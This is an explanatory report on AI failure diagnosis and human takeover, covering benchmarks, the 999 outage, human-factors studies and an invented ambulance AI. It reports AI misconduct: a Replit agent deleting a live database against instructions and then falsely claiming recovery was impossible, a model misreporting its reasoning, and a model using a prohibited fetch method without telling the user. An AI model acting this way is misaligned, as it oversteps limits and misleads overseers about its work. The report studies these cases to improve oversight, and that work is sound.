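Many current tests of machine diagnosis come from computing, where engineers look for the root cause of a failure in records of what each program was doing. In Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), an AI agent gets records from one of three business systems and must work out which part failed, why, and when. The test has 335 failures and over 68 gigabytes of data. An answer counts only if every requested item is right, with the time correct to within a minute. As of January 2025, the best agent had solved 11.3 per cent of the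 failures.

Scores have risen since. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9 per cent. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) cites RCAFlow, a system that scored 34 to 47 per cent depending on the dataset. But RCAFlow scored only 10 to 16 per cent when it was not given knowledge about faults in the systems it was diagnosing.

Gopal and Krishnan's own experiment supports this. They had an AI study its past mistakes on one installation and write rules about which readings indicate which fault. With those rules, the agent's score on a second, similar installation rose from 14.1 to 35.9 per cent. With rules the researchers had prepared with an AI's help, it scored 24.4 per cent. A prescribed five-step reasoning method didn't help. Scores were lower with it in all three conditions, and an agent with no rules solved 11 cases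 with the method and 22 without it, but these differences could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. An operator may therefore gain more by recording what past faults looked like than by telling the AI to reason carefully. NATS's engineers lacked this kind of local knowledge about how the message switch and the program interacted.

A correct diagnosis can come from bad reasoning. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on 500 cases labelled with the chain of events linking each cause to its symptoms. On average, the models named at least one faulty service in 76.0 per cent of cases, but connected it to the symptoms by a verified chain in only 61.5 per cent. They found the exact set of causes in 20.7 per cent. *DataTrace* (2026) treats diagnoses without such a chain as lucky guesses, and cites a similar problem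 in programming, where up to 23 per cent of one model's successful fixes came from chaotic or unverified work. A lucky diagnosis is still useful to a person in a hurry, but it gives them a false picture of how the failure spread.

The latest independent scores come from Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a test in which agents look for the causes of 59 failures in Kubernetes, software that runs large numbers of programs across many machines. An agent scores zero on a failure if it misses any true cause. Otherwise its score is the share of its named causes that are real, so naming one true cause and one false one scores 50 per cent. The best score was 47 per cent in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 56.2 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

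Longer investigations didn't improve scores in the May results. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps per case and scored 46 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30 per cent, because models that kept investigating tended to add false causes.

Two companies have published harder tests, but both sell diagnostic tools and so have an interest in general models failing. One of the tests, *ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues), gave five models live access to an online shop with 19 connected services. The best model found every cause in 25.3 per cent of medium-difficulty cases. When the only clue was a vague complaint such as "users are reporting site issues", the best score was 10 per cent. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in about 40 per cent of investigations.

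In Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench*, updated in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 65 per cent of trials. Models often identified the service with the loudest alarms as the cause, when it was usually only affected by the failure, or they reversed cause and effect. Astra made three attempts at each of 17 failures. It passed all three on 11 of them and none on the other six, so repeating the question would not have exposed its mistakes.

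| Test | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Every requested item right | 11.3% in January 2025, 34–47% since for the best system, with supplied knowledge |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | Exact set of causes | 20.7%, average of 11 models |
| ITBench-AA | All causes found, with a penalty for false ones | 47% in May 2026, 56.2% by late November |
| ORCA-Bench | Every cause found | 25.3% at medium difficulty, 10% on the hardest cases |
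| Blast Radius Bench | Right origin and enough of the chain | 65% in October 2026 |

These scores measure different things, so they can't be ranked against one another. Older tests may also make the agents look better than they are. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases in existing datasets, the service that caused the failure also showed the most obvious symptom.

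In all of them, a working AI examines some other system that has failed. An AI that diagnoses itself may have to reason with the broken part, or from data the fault has corrupted. The scores are therefore more relevant to a separate diagnostic agent than to the ambulance AI diagnosing itself, which could well do worse.

### The database that could be recovered

In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. He had told it to change nothing, according to the engineer Jack Vanlightly. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the data. In posts quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and got the data back.

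The agent's report was right about the deletion and wrong about whether anyone could reverse it. Lemkin thought the agent might have made up the answer or not known about the recovery options, but the effect on him was the same either way. A false statement that nothing can be done may never come to light, because it discourages people from making the attempt that would disprove it, whereas people usually discover a false claim that something has been fixed when the problem continues.

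Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company separated test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. These measures reduce the harm a mistaken agent can do and make recovery depend less on the agent's account of whether recovery is possible.

### What a developer found in its own model

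System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now include some evidence on false claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated review of about 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest worrying pattern was a confident final answer that the model's reasoning didn't support. In one case, the reasoning text showed the model guessing the answer to a puzzle because the question looked familiar, but its reply described an analysis of the shape that it had never carried out.

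Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use found that fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's outputs gave a seriously misleading account of how it had reached an answer. In one case, the model calculated 3,300, found that this wasn't among the options, and presented 3,600 as the result. The ambulance AI handles 5,760 calls a day at the storm's rate, so one false account in 10,000 would mean about one every two days. The true rate could be higher, because automated monitoring misses some cases and false accounts may be more common when a task is going badly.

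The model did very well on several tests designed to catch such behaviour. When asked to analyse data with a planted flaw, it pointed out the flaw every time. It almost always read the documentation before running an unfamiliar command that could change a system. It never shut off a healthy machine because of misleading evidence, but the right decision in that test was always to leave the machine alone, so a model that never acted would also have got a perfect score.

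These results are hard to reconcile with reports from people who tried the model before release, who complained of unsupported claims followed by dramatic retractions. One explanation is that the tests contain a definite flaw to find, while in everyday work the model can be wrong in many more ways. On the factual tests, Opus 5 answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also gave more wrong answers because it declined to answer less often.

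Developers' other claims are harder to assess. According to Artvoice's *Opus 4.8, Antropic's Latest Claude Model, Is Finally Here* (2026), Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than the previous version to leave flaws in code unmentioned. Without the previous version's rate, a manager can't tell how often Opus 4.8 still does this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), from September, describes broader tests that include impossible tasks. These are useful here because the only correct report is that the task can't be done. Anthropic has released newer models since then, including two on 9 November, according to its *Announcements*.

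### When should the machine hand over?

Engineers can train a system to pass some cases to people, an approach called learning to defer. The basic rule is to hand over if

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of switching

An expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. The figures below are invented. Suppose the ambulance AI is about to mark a call "can wait", and that missing a hidden emergency would do as much harm as losing 300 minutes of a call-taker's time.

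| | Quiet evening | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| AI's expected loss | 10% × 300 = 30 | 20% × 300 = 60 |
| Person's expected loss | 2% × 300 = 6 | 5% × 300 = 15 |
| Cost of switching | 6 minutes on the phone | 6 minutes, plus 50 for the harm of keeping others waiting |
| Total loss with a handover | 12 | 71 |
| Better choice | Hand over | Keep the call |

During the storm, the AI makes more mistakes, the call-taker is rushed and has less information, and each handover delays someone else. The AI should keep this call even though it is twice as likely to be wrong as on the quiet evening.

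The rule depends on accurate estimates. If an overconfident AI puts its chance of error on the quiet evening at 3 per cent instead of 10, it calculates a loss of 9 and wrongly keeps the call. The AI also needs to know how busy the staff are. A fixed rule, such as escalating every call below 90 per cent confidence, doesn't account for the queue and can overload the staff, much as Waymo's cars overloaded its remote agents in the San Francisco blackout. Each unnecessary request also gives staff a reason to take the next one less seriously.

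Asking for help late does a different kind of harm, because while the ambulance AI is failing silently, it wrongly puts about 14 emergencies an hour on the "can wait" list. If it warns the crew after 15 minutes, they have three or four emergencies to find. After an hour they have about 14, and it may be too late to help some of those patients.

A system can avoid part of this conflict by sending a warning well before it hands over any calls. A warning takes a few minutes of the supervisor's time and lets them call in staff and check a sample of labels. Handing over all the calls at once could be worse than leaving the failing AI in charge, because its sorting is still better than no sorting.

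### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should express as much confidence as the evidence supports and be honest about what it did, what it didn't do and any mistakes it made. It allows Claude to object to being stopped or corrected by the people with authority over it, but not to resist through deception or sabotage.

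Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should express uncertainty that would affect what the user does. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The 2025 versions also bar models from treating self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

Models don't always meet the aims set out in these documents. During Anthropic's internal use of Opus 5, the model fetched a web page by a method its instructions prohibited, after reasoning that the rule didn't apply. It didn't tell the user. Anthropic tests for such lapses in about 3,200 simulated sessions per model, scoring behaviour such as falsely claiming that a task is finished, concealing careless work and acting without required approval.

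Neither set of rules covers what happens next. A model that stops as soon as someone tells it to is safe in one sense, but an ambulance service cannot safely stop, so the operator still has to provide a fallback.

### What a useful report contains

The person taking over needs to know which parts of a report are facts and which are guesses. *JustDiag!* (2026), a system that diagnoses faults in computing services, records the evidence for each explanation, the alternatives it considered and any contradictions. It also records whether it stopped because it had solved the case or because it was still uncertain. Someone taking over a live service also needs to know what the system is doing now, what it has already tried, and what cannot be undone.

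The ambulance AI's report might look like this:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Observations | Since 21:10, the transcription program has marked 22% of words as unclear. The usual figure is 6%. |
| Inferences | Storm noise is probably making the labels less accurate, mostly for calls from the east of the city. |
| Rival explanations | A software update at 20:55 could have had the same effect. |
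| Actions under way | Four ambulance requests have no confirmation yet. |
| Already tried | A restart of the transcription program at 21:25 made no difference. |
| Cannot be undone | Twelve callers have hung up after advice to make their own way to hospital. |

Researchers have tested some of these parts separately. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, readers judged answers better when the wording matched the model's confidence, though they were answering questions and not running a service. Fang and colleagues found that many of the diagnoses they checked had no evidence behind them. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were less overconfident when instructed to look for faults, which gives some support to asking for rival explanations. Anthropic tests whether models misreport their own actions, but it does so in simulations.

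No published trial seems to have had operators take over a failing public service with a full report of this kind, so it isn't known whether they would read all six parts under pressure or act better if they did. People already use checklists to hand over patients and shifts, but a colleague can answer follow-up questions from experience, while a language model may make up an answer it doesn't have.

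Designers can reduce that risk by taking as much of the report as possible from ordinary records. The dispatch system already records the time of every ambulance request and restart, so a language model doesn't need to recall them. The model can then suggest explanations, which staff can compare with the records beside them. Anything the model reports as irreversible needs a separate check, preferably by trying a recovery on a copy of the data, because Lemkin would have lost his database if he had believed the agent.

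## What preparation makes a handover work?

A report from a failing AI helps only if the person receiving it is ready to act on it. In experiments, early warnings, spells of manual work and practice with failures all made people better at supervising automation. Hospitals made fewer errors after teaching doctors a fixed way to hand over patients. This evidence comes from simulated automation or from handovers between people, so it supports trying these measures with AI services but doesn't prove they work there. Staff also need to practise using the fallback. BT's engineers had not practised enough with theirs when Britain's emergency call system failed in June 2023.

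### The 999 failure

BT answers 999 calls for the whole UK, asks callers which service they need and transfers them to police, ambulance, fire or coastguard control rooms. On 25 June 2023 a fault disrupted this service for ten and a half hours. *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024), a summary of the decision by the communications regulator Ofcom, reports nearly 14,000 failed call attempts by 12,392 callers. Neither BT nor Ofcom described the system as AI.

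At 06:24, an error in a configuration file began making call handlers' software restart as soon as a call arrived. The error also logged handlers out and cut callers off during transfers. BT normally ran the service on three clusters of equipment, each able to carry all the traffic. According to BT Group's account of its internal investigation, no alarm showed which cluster was at fault, so at 07:25 the engineers decided to move every call to the backup system.

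BT's engineers tried to switch to the backup system at 07:31 and failed. Ofcom attributes this to human error, because BT had documented the instructions poorly and the team was unfamiliar with the process. The UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024) attributes it mainly to the complexity of the procedure, which BT has since simplified. The backup was ready to take calls, but the engineers took 15 minutes to realise that their attempt had failed. While trying to restore service, they put one of the three clusters back into operation, and it turned out to be the faulty one.

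Some calls got through until 07:31. After that none did until BT moved landline calls to the backup at 08:37 and mobile calls at 08:50. Even then, the backup struggled with demand, and it did not supply full location data, so control room staff had to ask callers where they were.

Ofcom fined BT for being unprepared, not for the original fault. Its *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) concludes that BT lacked clearly defined and tested procedures for such a failure, and that its backup could not adequately limit the harm. The government's review, however, found strong evidence of robust continuity plans, which BT and the emergency services tested regularly, though often separately. Both findings could be right, because a company can test that its backup starts without ever having the staff on duty on a Sunday morning switch to it using the written instructions.

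A full rehearsal would probably have exposed the poor instructions. Rehearsing with live calls carries some risk, but if engineers make a mistake at a quiet hour, they can switch back to the main system, which still works.

### Warning people before they have to act

An early warning lets people do part of the work of a takeover in advance. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, tested this with 41 drivers in a simulator. On some drives, the car gave a "monitoring request" 12 seconds before a zebra crossing, asking the driver to watch the road. If pedestrians were crossing, the car then asked the driver to take over 5 seconds before it would have hit them. On other drives, the car gave only the takeover request.

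After a monitoring request, drivers looked at the road and then handled the takeover better. They also reported a lower workload and more trust in the system. Another of Lu's experiments suggests why the extra seconds helped. Thirty-four people watched traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then placed the cars they had seen on a diagram. They judged the number of cars better after longer videos, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, so a 5-second warning is probably too short for a driver who hasn't been watching.

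The experiment can't show whether asking in two steps helped drivers or whether they benefited only from more notice. A single takeover request at 12 seconds might have worked as well, but drivers would have had to take over at every crossing, including the empty ones.

Zebra crossings are also unusually easy to predict, because they are on the map. An ambulance service can likewise warn its staff of a forecast storm, but an AI can't warn anyone of a fault it has not detected. Lu notes that people busy with something else easily neglect displays that continuously show a system's uncertainty. The ambulance service could therefore send occasional warnings to the supervisor and leave the call-takers to their calls. Lu's results show how drivers respond to a well-timed warning, but not whether an AI could time one well.

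### Taking the controls regularly

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of manual work makes people more watchful afterwards. The set-up resembled the 1993 complacency experiment, with an automated routine monitoring the engines during three half-hour sessions in a flight simulator. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes. In another group, only those who had been poor at spotting the routine's failures took it over. The task stayed automated throughout for the remaining participants.

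All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups given a manual spell caught significantly more afterwards, even though the routine was handling the engines again. The improvement may have come from renewed attention or from a fresher understanding of how the engines behaved. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual spell, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts or whether manual spells prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared.

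Manual work reduces the number of calls a service can handle. The invented ambulance crew can sort 60 calls an hour by hand, so it could sort every call on a quiet evening with 40 an hour, but not during the storm. All its manual practice would therefore be on ordinary calls. That would keep up its basic skills but wouldn't prepare it to choose among 240 callers, which it would have to practise in a simulator. Giving periods of manual work only to the people who need them reduces capacity less, but the manager then has to know who is missing the AI's failures, which is hard to tell when a reliable AI produces few real ones.

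The participants supervised a simulated routine, not a learned model. The Polish colonoscopy clinics could run a useful trial with real AI by having some doctors regularly perform examinations without the software, then comparing their later unaided results with those of their colleagues.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

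In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only been told about failures, 80 per cent did not notice in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced them. When the aid missed another fault later, 22 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second did not notice in time. The percentages are imprecise because each group had only about a dozen students, but the pattern is plausible. The first group seem to have learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. It is far better for operators to have that experience in a simulator than during a storm.

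The students learned only a narrow lesson, however. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 per cent of them followed it, with no real difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which students who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did no extra checking while the aid was silent. Call-takers would therefore need to practise with both emergencies that the AI has marked "can wait" and harmless calls that it has marked urgent.

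A larger experiment supports training people on false diagnoses. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students use a similar aid that gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no clear difference.

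Practice with failures reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that training could not prevent automation bias, which seems to conflict with these results unless "prevent" means stopping the errors altogether. This training may be unable to prevent some errors. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, and four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw.

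One drawback is lower trust. Students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment who saw the aid fail early trusted it less, and their trust never caught up with that of students who had not seen a failure. They didn't take measurably longer to decide, but call-takers with lower trust might reject good labels when they have no time to check them.

Training for an AI service would also go out of date. A new version of a model may fail in new ways, and staff who have practised spotting the old errors may not look for the new ones. There is also less evidence on failure training with AI. The doctors in Pakistan still accepted planted errors after a 20-hour course, but taking a course on judging AI output is different from being misled by it. The radiologists in the mammography study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes had almost the reverse of failure training, since the first ten suggestions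 they saw were deliberately correct. It would be useful to repeat that study with a group that sees a wrong suggestion first.

### What hospitals learned about handing over patients

I-PASS is a widely used method for handing over patients between doctors at a change of shift. The outgoing doctor covers, in a fixed order, how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, what remains to be done and what might happen next. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back so that either of them can catch a misunderstanding.

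*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), by Starmer and colleagues, measured errors in nine hospitals before and after trainee doctors adopted a structured handover method. Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* (2026), a company's summary of the study, reports that across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3.

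The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the improvement. The programme also included communication training, senior doctors who observed handovers and a campaign to keep the method in use. A control room that copied only the checklist might therefore gain much less.

Later work found that the habit can last. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handovers and found improvement in eight of nine elements after 18 months. They found no clear difference in readmissions, so more complete handovers don't always lead to measurably healthier patients. The burden on staff seems modest, since AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, reports that the original programme did not disrupt the trainees' work.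 *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* says it is less clear how well the method lasts among more experienced doctors.

All these handovers took place between people who understood the same job. An AI could fill in most of the headings, much like the ambulance AI's report in the previous section, but the final step, where the supervisor repeats the situation back, is harder to copy because a language model may agree with a mistake. It would be safer for the supervisor to repeat the situation to a colleague who has the call records open.

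### Handing over less

Designers can also make a handover easier by giving people less to take over. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) lists several traditional ways of dividing work between people and machines, including giving each task to whichever does it better. In the storm, the AI is much better at answering 240 calls in an hour, and people are better at judging a call that the AI has misheard. Staff could therefore take back the decision about who can wait and leave the AI to answer the phone. They can do this only if engineers have built the system so that staff can switch off one function without losing the others.

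If people still have too much work after a smaller handover, the service has to reduce demand. NATS did this with hourly limits on flights. An ambulance service can't schedule emergencies, but it can divert some calls in an order that managers have agreed beforehand, starting with those where a mistake does least harm. The first step could be to play a recorded message to callers reporting an incident the service already knows about, and the next could be to give people with minor problems the number of another service.

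Such measures have limits. BT's handlers normally filter out about 30 per cent of 999 calls, mostly repeat calls, misdials and nuisance calls. If the invented city filtered out the same share, 168 calls an hour would remain, nearly three times what the crew can handle.

The alternative service must also exist and be ready. During the 999 failure, some organisations told the public to ring 101 for the police or 111 for medical help, but this advice doesn't work in places such as Northern Ireland, according to the UK government's review. The fire service and coastguard had no alternative number. The government issued its own statement to the media at about 15:45, more than nine hours after the trouble began.

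Failed calls can also add to the load. Control room staff rang back people the fault had cut off, and many of those involved believe that callers' repeated attempts to get through contributed to delays later in the day.

### A fallback that fails differently

A fallback should not share the fault that disabled the main system. NATS's backup had the same fault as its main system because both ran the same software. An AI service could have this problem if its fallback is a second copy of its model, or another company's product that runs on the same underlying model. Using a different supplier for the fallback also helps if the first supplier goes out of business, has an outage, or has no engineers free to help.

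The fallback can be much simpler than the AI. Suppose a recorded voice on a separate phone system asks callers whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, and they answer on the keypad. Suppose this system flags 60 per cent of urgent calls and 10 per cent of the others. The table compares this fallback with the AI during the storm. It uses the catch rates from earlier sections and assumes that the crew spends any spare time on unflagged calls chosen at random.

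| How the service sorts calls | Urgent callers reached per hour, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| No sorting | 12 |
| Recorded questions alone | 30 |
| AI failing silently | 35 |
| Failing AI and recorded questions together, with one extra call-taker | 42 |
| AI working normally | 46 |

The recorded questions alone reach more urgent callers than the failing AI only if the AI's catch rate falls below about 58 per cent. Using both works better than using either alone because the questions pick up some of the emergencies that the AI misses. Together they flag about 70 calls an hour, and each call-taker can handle 10, so using both requires one more person. The benefit would be smaller if both methods tended to miss the same callers, such as people too confused to describe their symptoms or press a key.

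An independent fallback costs money even though the service seldom uses it, and staff must practise with it. It must also have enough capacity. BT's backup worked once engineers had switched to it, but Ofcom found that it could not handle demand that BT might reasonably have expected.

People deciding whether to use the fallback need instruments that don't depend on the main system. BT's engineers couldn't see which cluster was faulty, but control rooms noticed a sharp drop in calls, and the government heard of problems from third parties before BT told it. In the invented city, a phone exchange that counts calls independently of the AI could show how many people are ringing, how many have reached a person and how many have given up. These counts wouldn't reveal a wrong label, so staff would still need to check some calls.

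### When nobody should take over

Sometimes the best response to a failure is not to hand control to a person. Lu showed 32 people simulated traffic and asked what they would do. When a car ahead was stopping and they had watched for 9 seconds, they chose correctly only 75 per cent of the time. A car that can brake or park by itself may do better than a driver who has to work out what is happening. Similarly, it may be better to let a pump shut down safely while engineers look for the fault.

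An impaired system can be better than a rushed takeover. BT's callers would probably have fared better between 07:31 and 08:37 if the engineers had left the faulty system running, because it was still connecting some calls. The failed switch is evidence against unrehearsed intervention, but only weak evidence against intervention in general, because callers could get through again once a later attempt succeeded.

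Engineers can automate the choice between stopping, switching to the fallback and carrying on if a failure is easy to detect and the right response is always the same. But an automatic rule won't trigger if a failure is silent, and it can quickly trigger a useless response, as happened at NATS when the system automatically switched to the backup. In an ambulance service, the choice also determines which callers wait, and a public body should be able to name the person who made it.

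This reply is convincing, but it changes the skills the person needs. A supervisor who can't run the service by hand can still choose well among a few options if the service has tested them and agreed in advance when to use each one. Preparing one or two supervisors to make that choice is also much easier than keeping a whole crew ready to do the AI's job.

### A staged handover in the invented city

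In the previous section, the ambulance AI reported that storm noise had been affecting its transcripts since 21:10. The timeline below is an invented example of how the service might respond if it had prepared well. The last column shows what supports each step.

| Time | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Months before | The crew sorts calls by hand on quiet evenings and trains with examples of the AI's failures. | Evidence from laboratory simulations |
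| 21:30 | The AI warns the supervisor and keeps sorting calls. | Evidence from a driving simulator |
| 21:32 | The supervisor compares the warning with the phone exchange's counts and calls in four trained colleagues. The separate phone system puts the recorded questions to everyone marked "can wait" since 21:10. | Judgement |
| 21:35 | The four colleagues start ringing people whose answers suggest danger. | Judgement, supported by a calculation with invented figures |
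| 21:47 | They have found two emergencies. The supervisor declares a partial handover and repeats the situation back to a colleague. | Judgement for the declaration, hospital evidence for repeating back |
| 21:50 | One colleague joins the crew, which answers calls flagged by either the AI or the questions. The other three check the remaining calls. | Judgement, supported by the same calculation |
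| 22:20 | The supervisor reviews the checks and decides whether to keep using the AI's labels. | Judgement |
| After the repair | The AI takes back non-urgent calls first and the rest later. | BT's practice in 2023, not a trial |

The colleagues ring the flagged callers first, rather than a random sample, because they need to find patients quickly. Between 21:10 and 21:30 the failing AI would have marked about 66 calls "can wait", including about five emergencies. The recorded questions would flag about nine of the 66, and on average three of those nine would be emergencies. With a normally working AI, the average would be about one emergency in every two such batches. Four people can ring eight callers in 12 minutes, so the supervisor gets useful evidence by 21:47, and the patients they find get help straight away.

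The colleagues should next call people who don't answer the questions, because someone who has collapsed can't press a key. They should also ring the twelve callers who hung up after the AI advised them to make their own way to hospital. They can then check a random sample of the remaining "can wait" calls to estimate how many emergencies the AI is still missing.

The supervisor on duty declares the handover, or a named deputy does if the supervisor can't be reached. NATS had nobody in charge of its incident as a whole. The declaration should go immediately to ambulance crews, hospitals and neighbouring services, which may receive calls from people who can't get through. BT Group didn't email the emergency services until 08:01, 97 minutes after its fault began.

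During the partial handover, the AI may still answer calls, transcribe them and mark them urgent. It may no longer end a call or send a caller to hospital without an ambulance, because a mistake could leave the service unable to reach a patient. If the random checks suggest that the AI is catching well under 60 per cent of emergencies, the supervisor should stop using its urgency labels and rely on the recorded questions. There will be little evidence after half an hour, so this decision will depend partly on what the technicians have found.

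Staff need more evidence than a successful restart before they give control back to the AI. BT returned non-emergency calls to the healthy clusters at 11:54 and waited about three hours before it began moving emergency calls. The ambulance service could let the repaired AI label calls while staff continue to make the decisions, then check a random 60 of the calls it labels "can wait". If the service accepts the AI only when at most one of the 60 is urgent, a working AI would pass 82 per cent of the time and one that was still failing would pass about 6 per cent of the time. The check would take three people two hours.

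If the AI is tested after the storm, when the phone lines are clear, it could pass and still fail in the next storm. Before relying on it in bad weather, the service should run the recordings from that night through the repaired system and check whether it finds the emergencies it missed.
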